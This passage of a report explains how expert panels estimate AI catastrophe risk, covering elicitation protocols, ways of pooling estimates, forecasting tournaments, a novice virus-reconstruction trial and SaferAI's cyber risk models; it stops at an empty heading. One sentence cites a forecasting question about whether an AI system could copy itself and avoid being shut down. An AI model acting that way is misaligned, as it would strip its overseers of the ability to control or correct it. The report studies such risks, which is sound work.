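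Cross-validation deals with the second problem by setting the weights on some of the seed questions and scoring them on the rest. Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 with 33 professional studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of them. But the score was still calibration multiplied by information. Equal weights were better calibrated on the held-out questions, and performance weights won because their distributions were about twice as informative. A company that cares most about not underestimating a disaster might reasonably prefer equal weights.

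Critics also object that the calibration score is not a "proper" scoring rule (one on which people score best, on average, by stating what they really believe) and that the weights depend on which seed questions the analyst picks. Calleo used a proper rule in a simulation with eight experts, 20 seed questions and 40 new ones. Weighting every expert by C × I reduced the error by 16% to 19% compared with equal weights. When the analyst also chose the cut-off that performed best on the seed questions, as Cooke recommends, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts and most of the gain disappeared. Even the 16% to 19% gain is only suggestive, because the simulated experts were exactly as good on the new questions as on the seed questions, and real experts may not be.

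Seed questions can also be too similar. If AI progress surprises everyone, an expert who answered ten seed questions about AI test scores may get all ten wrong for the same reason, and the formula counts them as ten separate mistakes. Calleo estimates that in three published studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

Performance weights are most useful when some of the panel are bad at estimating. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), which used language models in place of human experts, found that simple averaging did well when all the models were strong but worse when some were unreliable. For an AI catastrophe, where good seed questions are scarce, equal weights are the safer default. A few seed questions are still worth asking, because they show experts how overconfident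 they are before they answer the real question.

| Protocol | When it suits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Many experts and many questions | Repeated questionnaires over weeks or months, with some people dropping out |
| IDEA | 10 to 20 experts and up to about 30 questions | Two weeks to four months of preparation, then two to six weeks |
| SHELF | A few decisive quantities and a need for one agreed answer | A skilled facilitator and a workshop that everyone attends |
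| Cooke's model | Experts of uneven quality and good data for seed questions | Writing ten or more seed questions and teaching experts to state percentiles |

### What goes wrong

Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow, so the truth falls outside them too often. Seed questions reveal this quickly. Calleo recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 published studies and found that 75% had a calibration score below 0.05, when only about 5% of well-calibrated experts should score that low. Some of these low scores may be due to seed questions that were similar to one another, but even if the questions carried only half as much information as their number suggests, 52.5% of the experts would still have scored below 0.05.

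Anchoring happens when people stay too close to a number they have seen, even an irrelevant one. An organiser can detect it by showing two halves of a panel different starting figures and checking whether their answers differ. Hemming and colleagues recommend holding back background data until after the first round, so that the experts begin with their own reasoning. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, checked for anchoring by asking a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one person, and a small error would have been harder to spot than the planted ones.

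Answers that bunch at 1% or 5% often indicate a badly designed form. If people can enter only whole percentages, someone who believes 0.02% has to choose between 0% and 1%, so answers will cluster at those two values. When Parry and colleagues asked about a major epidemic in 2028, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less. A form limited to whole percentages would have excluded those answers and the median of 0.3%. It helps to ask for "1 in how many?" and to give familiar rare events for comparison, so that people have the chance to consider 1 in 10,000 before they answer 1 in 100.

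Organisers sometimes get the answer they want by choosing experts for their views, often without meaning to. Most of a panel recruited at AI safety conferences will already be worried, while a panel of product managers will probably be relaxed. This kind of selection may have happened if experts' answers depend strongly on how they were recruited, or if their opinions on regulation predict their probabilities. It is better to set the selection criteria before contacting anyone and to report different groups separately. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks, specialists and superforecasters gave very different estimates, and a single combined figure would have hidden the difference.

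Problems also arise when one specialist has to judge a chain of events that spans several fields. To estimate the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack, someone has to know about virology, language models, terrorists and public health. A virologist may give equally narrow ranges for how many terrorists would try and how well a virus would grow, although she knows much less about terrorists. Her written reasons will often reveal this, because they will discuss only the virus.

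Murray and colleagues face the same difficulty with cyberattacks, since few people know both AI and the relevant kinds of attack. They use IDEA and have one panel estimate every step in the chain, because estimating one step helps people estimate the next. Each expert needs up to a month of part-time work to finish one model. Another option is to give each step to its own specialists, who must then be told exactly what to assume about the earlier steps. For biology, using separate specialists seems worth the extra organisation because the steps involve such different fields.

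To save time, Murray and colleagues also used a language model to simulate five different cybersecurity experts. Its estimates were close to those of one of the two human groups, so it may be useful for a first draft. But five experts simulated by the same model will tend to share its mistakes, so an organiser should not count them as five independent experts.

### Forecasting a trial of AI help for novices

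Experts can rarely test their judgement on anything close to a catastrophe, but a laboratory trial in 2025 let some of them do so. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. They had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus by putting DNA into cells. Everyone had laboratory materials, internet access and very little instruction. A randomly chosen group could also use several language models from the summer of 2025, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards.

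Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters did best and the virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, did worst. The biosecurity experts' median fell between those of the other two groups. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. One plausible reason for the virologists' result is that experts forget how hard their work is for beginners.

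The ranking also depends on what the forecast is for. The superforecasters came closest on how many novices would succeed, but their medians implied that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' implied an increase of a third. In the trial, AI made no detectable difference. The virologists were arguably no worse at forecasting the increase, which is what a developer needs to know to judge how much its model adds to the danger.

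The trial is stronger evidence about the overall success rate than about the effect of AI. The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other. If the median forecast of 27% had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded, so that forecast was clearly too high. But nine successes in total are too few to rule out that AI doubled a novice's chances.

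Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Their median epidemic forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, but only 26 people lowered their forecasts, while 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The forecasters also agreed more closely the second time. They had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, so some of the added agreement may come from following the group.

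The small change in the forecasts was reasonable. The trial used models from mid-2025, and the epidemic question is about 2028, when models will be much better. The question also covers laboratory accidents, which have nothing to do with novices. Parry and colleagues asked what would happen if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast of an epidemic rose to 0.7% in that case, and to 1.3% if half the novices succeeded with AI. A developer can use these answers to judge in advance how worrying a future trial's results would be, although, as with the virology test, people may not change their minds as they predicted.

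Most of the forecasters didn't expect such a result soon. Their median prediction was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

### The Delphi study of 272 AI experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent exercise of this kind, the survey of 272 experts whose two scenarios came up earlier. The survey was a Delphi study with three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts came from 37 countries, and 79% completed all three rounds. They considered 24 areas of risk, from loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons, but each expert rated the severity only of those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each area.

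For each area, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. The catastrophic level included a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts did this twice, once assuming "pragmatic mitigations" and once assuming "business as usual", in which organisations and governments would continue their existing work on AI risks but add nothing new.

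These were some of the highest average probabilities among the 18 areas that reached 10% under business as usual:

| Area of risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with mitigations, every area stayed at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues point out that many risk-management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years intolerable. That would be a strong argument for regulation if the experts' numbers were accurate, but the study provides no way to check. It had no seed questions, so nobody knows which experts are well calibrated. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A heading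 on their summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, omits this caveat and presents the 10% as a fact about the risks.

Three features of the design could have raised the estimates. Experts could nominate themselves, and worried people may have been keener to take part. Each expert also rated the risks closest to their own work, which they may take more seriously than others do. Finally, because the form had five levels, someone with no idea what would happen might have split the points evenly, giving catastrophe 20%, which is close to the highest averages in the study. There is no direct evidence that people did this, but a second group with a different number of levels would have shown whether it mattered.

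Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is weaker support than it sounds, because estimates of 1% and 10% would also meet that standard, and a regulator might tolerate a 1% risk but not a 10% risk.

The definition of catastrophe also makes the results hard to use. A cyberattack that cost $110 billion and a war that killed two million people would both count, although most people would pay far more to prevent the war. Two experts who answered 15% may have had very different events in mind. A loss of $50 billion also fit none of the levels, because "severe" financial losses stopped at $10 billion and catastrophic ones began at $100 billion.

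Combining the probabilities for the 18 areas into one large number would also be a mistake, because the areas overlap a great deal. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the areas were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer it.

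The study also can't show which risks are easiest to reduce. The largest drops between the scenarios were mostly in the areas that started highest, which had more room to fall. Experts had to decide for themselves what "pragmatic" efforts would include, so one may have imagined better testing and another an international treaty.

The study is more useful for deciding which risks to examine first, which was its main purpose. Even for that purpose, small differences in the ranking mean little. The 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and competition (12.0% to 21.6%) overlap, and they reflect only how much the experts' answers varied. Different people also rated different areas, so one risk may rank above another simply because the people who study it are more pessimistic.

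## Combining estimates that differ by orders of magnitude

Suppose a company asks five experts for the annual chance that a release causes an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. They answer 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.2%, 1% and 5%, so the highest answer is 500 times the lowest. A board that wants one figure can combine these answers in three common ways.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the answers divided by five, and the median is the middle answer. To find the geometric mean of odds, the analyst turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so that 5% becomes 1 to 19. She multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and turns the result back into a probability. This is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds (log-odds), and is also called logarithmic pooling.

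| Rule | Pooled annual risk | Expected deaths a year | Risk if the lowest answer were 0.0001% | Risk if the highest answer were 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.25% | 1,250 | 1.25% | 2.25% |
| Median | 0.2% | 200 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.22% | 220 | 0.09% | 0.26% |

The mean is about six times the other two figures, so the choice of figure could easily determine whether the company releases the model. Four-fifths of the mean comes from the expert who said 5%.

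### What speaks for each rule

The mean is the right choice if one of the five has the correct figure and the board has no idea which. Each expert then has a one in five chance of being right, and the overall risk is the average of their answers. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, adds that decisions depend on probabilities, not their logarithms. If one expert moves from 1% to 2%, her estimate of expected deaths rises by 1,000 a year, while another's move from 0.01% to 0.0001% lowers his by only about ten.

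A reader of the essay replied with the example of a lottery. Nine people say that a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, and anyone who believes it will waste a lot of money on tickets. So the mean is sensible only if the outlier might be right, but even a small chance of that can matter. If the board gives the expert who said 5% only a 5% chance of being right, and divides the rest equally among the other four, the risk is still 0.55%, and nearly half of that comes from her estimate. The organiser should therefore find out why she said 5% before pooling the estimates.

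As with the starfish panel, the median limits the effect of outliers whether they are wrong or right. It would still be 0.2% if the two most worried experts had seen test results that the others hadn't and had answered 50% and 90%.

The geometric mean of odds responds to every answer, and to low answers as strongly as to high ones. This makes sense if an expert who says one in a million has good reasons for not saying one in ten thousand. But a single answer of zero makes the pooled risk zero, whatever the other experts say.

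The best-known theoretical advantage of the geometric mean of odds is "external Bayesianity". Suppose all five experts agree that new evidence multiplies the odds of an epidemic by four. With the geometric mean of odds, the board gets the same figure whether it pools the experts' estimates before or after the update. With the arithmetic mean, it gets 4.8% if it pools before and 4.5% if it pools after, but this difference is much smaller than the gap between 1.25% and 0.22%.

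When exactly one of several outcomes must happen, arithmetic averages of experts' probabilities add up to 100%, but log-odds averages may not. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three such outcomes. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. Averaging log-odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, while the arithmetic mean gives each a third. An analyst can rescale the 32.5% figures to total 100%, but then the estimate for one outcome depends on whether the experts were also asked about the others.

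According to comments under the same essay, both the median and the average of log-odds have consistently beaten the mean on yes-or-no questions at the forecasting site Metaculus. This is a good reason to use them for ordinary forecasts, but weaker evidence for using them on rare disasters, where underestimating the risk may do far more harm than overestimating it and forecasting scores don't reflect that difference.

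All three rules give a figure between the lowest and highest answers, but the best estimate is sometimes outside that range. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) explains that when experts have independent evidence, an analyst should add together the changes in log-odds from each piece of evidence instead of averaging. Suppose two biologists both start at 0.1%. One sees a worrying laboratory result, the other sees unrelated intelligence about a terrorist group, and each moves to 1%. Each piece of evidence has multiplied the odds by about ten, so somebody who knew both should be at about 9%, although any average would give 1%. On most panels, the experts' evidence isn't independent because they have read the same papers. The organiser can check by asking what evidence each expert used.

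A geometric average can also cause problems when experts give whole probability curves, for example for the number of people an epidemic would infect. If one expert's curve centres on a thousand and another's on a million, the average can put most of the weight on values in between that both experts thought unlikely. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of methods for clinical trials, gives this as a reason analysts often prefer the arithmetic average.

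For a decision about expected harm, the arithmetic mean is the best default of the three, provided someone has checked the highest answers for mistakes. The board should also see all five answers, because it can't tell from 1.25% alone that four of the five experts think the risk is lower.

### The 2022 tournament and the attempt to find agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks tested whether experts who differ this much would move closer together if they talked for long enough. From June to October, 169 specialists and superforecasters exchanged arguments and could earn money by persuading one another.

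*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that the median AI expert's final answer was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. Those medians differ about eightfold, but the AI experts disagreed even more among themselves. A quarter of them said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less, a 48-fold gap. Few people had changed their minds by the time they gave these final answers.

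One possible explanation was that some participants had seen little of the arguments about AI before, and had to consider them alongside nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran the adversarial collaboration mentioned earlier, which dealt only with AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants spent eight weeks reading, discussing the subject online and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. In the project, "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

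The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Even this small movement overstates the effect of the debate, because three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to notice AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

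The participants also did not expect events to settle the matter soon. One of the best questions they found was whether, by 2030, METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

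The sceptics and the worried participants agreed on more than one would expect from their headline figures. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of a broader set of terrible outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. They disagreed mainly about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. This disagreement reflected their general views of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried participants from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

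Pooling the two groups' estimates gives a figure that isn't close to what the typical member of either group believes. The arithmetic mean of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. The median of everyone's answers would depend on how many people from each group were invited. With 12 sceptics and ten worried participants, it would fall among the sceptics' answers, and reversing the numbers would move it to the worried group's. The institute also picked people because they disagreed, so the even split isn't evidence of how opinion divides among experts in general. Reporting the groups separately avoids these problems and lets the board check whether its decision depends on which group is right.

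### Whether track records show whom to weight

Past accuracy gives a board little reason to give one group's estimates more weight than the other's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the groups on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Participants' short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with how high they put the long-run risks.

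On the AI questions alone, the specialists did better than the superforecasters, although both groups underestimated progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the specialists had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three others about AI test scores, the specialists gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, against 9.7% for the superforecasters.

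It is hard to say how much extra weight the specialists should get for this. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same surprise, that language models improved quickly, and if they count as a single event the ratio is nearer 2.5 to 1. The specialists may also have done well on AI because they expect technology in general to advance quickly. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. Even forecasters who correctly predicted that AI would be good at mathematics may be wrong about the risk that it will kill people, which is a different question.

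Individual forecasters in the tournament also did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. This is little support for the sceptics' view of catastrophes, because someone using that rule would predict no catastrophe every year and score perfectly until one happened.

Evidence from older forecasts is also inconclusive. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on a second subject.

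Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic track record is long enough to show that a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives an estimate below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster had the better score under a common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

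Those figures depend on giving the two forecasters different questions, most of them about events that aren't rare. If both answered the same questions about rare events, the difference would appear much sooner. As calculated earlier, about 255 independent non-events would favour someone who always said 0.1% over someone who always said 1% by 10 to 1. An organiser could ask about that many possible factory accidents or disease outbreaks. This would show who exaggerates those dangers, although perhaps not who exaggerates the danger from AI. Without such a test, equal weights are still safer, and the board should also look at the experts' reasons.

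### When the argument itself may be wrong

Very low answers need a check of their own. Suppose a report concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound,

P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A).

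Suppose the argument looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001,

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the risk in the example would be about one in 100,000.

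"Probing the Improbable" divides an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and calculations, so that each can be checked for flaws. In a safety analysis of an AI model, the theory might explain what makes viruses hard to build, the model might list the steps an attacker has to complete, and the calculation might multiply the probabilities of those steps. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 99% and the calculation 99.9%, the whole argument has a 98.8% chance of being sound. Arithmetic can be wrong even when lives depend on it. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that staff get 1% to 2% of doses wrong.

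A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report claims. But when the claimed risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher. For the same reason, correcting for possible flaws makes little difference to moderate estimates and would slightly reduce very high ones.

The risk if the argument is flawed is usually the hardest part of the calculation to estimate. If that risk were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only about two in a billion. Anyone who uses the formula to challenge a safety argument should therefore explain why the danger would be real if the argument failed. A second argument can also lower the total. If it is independent of the first and also has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, both will fail only once in a million cases, and the total in the original example falls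 to about two in a billion. Arguments from two teams that rely on the same untested theory are not independent, so they don't provide this protection.

No safety argument can support the smallest probabilities people have given. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at a particle collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, far less than the chance of a mistake in any human reasoning.

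The correction also reduces the disagreement on the five-expert panel. Suppose each expert's reasoning has a 2% chance of being badly wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is. The lowest answer then rises from 0.01% to about 0.03% and the highest falls from 5% to 4.92%, so the highest is 165 times the lowest rather than 500 times. The correction helps the geometric mean of odds most. If the lowest answer had been one in a million, the correction would have raised that mean from 0.09% to 0.27%. The organiser should first ask whether the experts have already allowed for their own mistakes, because otherwise the analyst may count them twice.

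### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor think no correction or pooling rule can make estimates of the risk of extinction from AI a sound basis for public policy. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. She can point to similar past events, as a car insurer does, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened. She can calculate the risk from a theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and the institutions that govern it will develop. Otherwise she can only offer her judgement and her track record, and they argue that a record on other questions is little evidence of her accuracy on this one.

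They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging many answers doesn't remove a bias that most of the forecasters share.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about scoring is less convincing. Under one common rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so they conclude that an unsure forecaster will report the higher end of her range. But they explain in a note that such rules reward people for reporting the mean of their range. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right should therefore report 0.505%. They suggest that the median might be closer to what people intuitively mean by a true belief. But a decision-maker should want the mean, because it gives the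 correct expected harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most serious argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and an expert estimate of 3% isn't such a reason if the experts can't explain it. The argument is much weaker for a company deciding about its own product, and they say that forecasts may be helpful to companies.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), written before their essay, answers a similar objection. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned against the launch. It argues that whenever doing nothing is one of the options, someone has to work with imprecise and contested estimates because there is nothing better. The paper is right about the need to choose, but it doesn't show that writing the estimates as numbers improves the choice.

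There is some evidence that numbers make forecasts more accurate, though Narayanan and Kapoor would rather "cut the charade of quantification" and let experts say in words that they are worried. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes a study of geopolitical forecasts in which the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that replacing numbers with phrases or a few broad categories made forecasts less accurate, especially those by the most accurate forecasters. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman said precise numbers were especially valuable for very rare events. Those events were still far more ordinary than human extinction, so the finding can't show that a forecaster can tell a 0.1% chance of extinction from a 1% chance.

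A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also replied that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction is also a forecast without past cases. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". The reader asks why the policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. Taken literally, the requirement that policies help even if the risk is negligible would also rule out most insurance, since a town that was certain never to have a fire would waste its money on a fire brigade.

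The objection is weaker for narrower questions, such as the chance of an epidemic after a particular release, because experts can draw on past epidemics and trials with novices. The demand that forecasters publish their evidence and method is reasonable for any question.

### Belief and plausibility

A single probability also hides how much the expert doesn't know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that experts report two further quantities from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

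His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your belief that a star will come up is 1/6. At least two sides don't, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you have to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 represents the three sides you haven't seen, and it would close if you saw them.

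For an expert, Lohn divides 100% between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. Her probability is the evidence for it as a share of all the evidence she has. Two people can then have the same evidence for a catastrophe and still give very different probabilities. Lohn shows this with the starting figures from the adversarial collaboration, 0.1% and 25%:

| | Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
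|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Sceptics, on one reading | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Worried group, on one reading | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

On this reading, the groups agree on how strong the evidence for catastrophe is but disagree on how much evidence there is against it. Nobody asked the participants for these figures, so the real division may be quite different. Lohn infers from their arguments that the worried group probably had more evidence for a catastrophe in mind. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

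The answers are harder to combine than probabilities. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined belief rises to 32% because both have some evidence for a catastrophe, and the plausibility is 100% because neither has any evidence against it. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, Dempster's rule, a standard method, gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule, which counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

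The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because Dempster's rule in effect starts from a 50% chance of catastrophe and so treats both figures as evidence against one. If the analyst started from 1% instead, the same two figures would count as independent evidence for a catastrophe, and ordinary probability theory would combine them into 81%. Starting from 50% is rarely sensible for a catastrophe, so an analyst who uses the rule should justify it.

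Lohn admits that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that policymakers should be as sceptical of these numbers as of probabilities. Experts have had much less practice at giving these numbers than at giving probabilities. A forecaster's probabilities can be compared with what happens, but it is unclear how anyone would check a statement such as "I am 70% ignorant". The two extra questions are worth asking even if the analyst never combines the answers, because the answers show whether an expert who says 1% has looked hard and found little or has hardly looked.

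A decision-maker who receives a wide interval can first work out the risk at which her choice would change. Suppose a government thinks the annual risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is between 0.01% and 5%. It is considering a screening programme that would halve the risk, and it will pay up to $5 million to save a life. If the programme costs $10 million a year, it has to save two lives a year on average to be worthwhile, which it does if the risk is at least 0.004%. The whole interval is above that, so the government should pay without waiting for the experts to agree. If the programme costs $20 billion a year, the risk would have to be at least 8%, which is above the whole interval, so the government should refuse.

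If the programme costs $100 million, the break-even risk is 0.04%, which is inside the interval. The government still only needs to know whether the risk is above 0.04%, not whether it is 0.2% or 5%. Four of the five experts on the panel say it is above 0.04%. If that doesn't convince the government, it can pay for research on that question, or start with a smaller programme and expand or cancel it later.

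Always acting on the same end of the interval would be a mistake. A regulator who banned everything with a high plausibility of catastrophe would ban almost any technology that nobody had studied, because plausibility is high whenever there is little evidence against a danger. A regulator who acted only on belief would allow the same technologies, which would give developers a reason not to look for evidence of harm.

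## Building a risk estimate from test results

The five experts on that panel each gave a single estimate for the whole path from a release to an epidemic. A developer may instead have a test result, such as its model solving 22 of 40 hacking problems, which is neither the probability of an attack nor an amount of damage. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that such a score is an input to a risk model (a step-by-step breakdown of a harmful scenario) rather than its output.

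For attacks that people commit with AI's help, the basic formula is

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups by 20%, the attempts per group by 20%, the chance of success by 50% and the damage per success by 10%, the expected harm rises to about $24 million a year. None of the four increases is dramatic, but together they multiply the expected harm by about 2.4 (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.1).

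### SaferAI's method

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has built a six-step method on this formula. Murray and colleagues describe the method in the paper in which they tested a reviewer with falsified probabilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

The analysts begin by choosing scenarios. Combining every type of attacker, target and attack would give about 560, so they keep nine that are common, realistic and likely to change with AI. These range from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

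The analysts then split each scenario into the four quantities in the formula, and split the chance of success further into the steps of an attack. If the attacker has to complete every step, the analysts multiply the probabilities. If either of two independent routes is enough, the chance of success is P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B), so routes with chances of 30% and 20% give a combined chance of 44%.

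Each quantity needs a baseline, the value it would have if AI gave attackers no real help. SaferAI took these baselines mostly from reports by police, government agencies and security companies. An expert reviewed each model. The data are poor because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

To estimate what AI changes, the method uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. SaferAI chose Cybench, with 40 problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. An expert answers questions of this form: if this is the hardest problem that an AI system can reliably solve, and criminals have full access to the system, what is their chance of completing this step? In one scenario, each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of difficulty, which meant 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in both rounds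 of the IDEA protocol. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed. The estimates can be reused, so when a new model comes out, a developer can run the benchmarks on it and look up the estimates for its score.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from a curve fitted to that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of annual harm. Each run takes all its values from the same expert so that a pessimist's estimates aren't mixed with other experts' estimates.

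Multiplying everyone's best guesses would be quicker, but it would usually give too low a figure. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses a curve whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If a curve runs from 10 to 100 groups and peaks at 20, its mean is 31.7, or 1.58 times the most likely value. Multiplying three such quantities gives a mean about four times the product of their most likely values.

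### What the cyber models found

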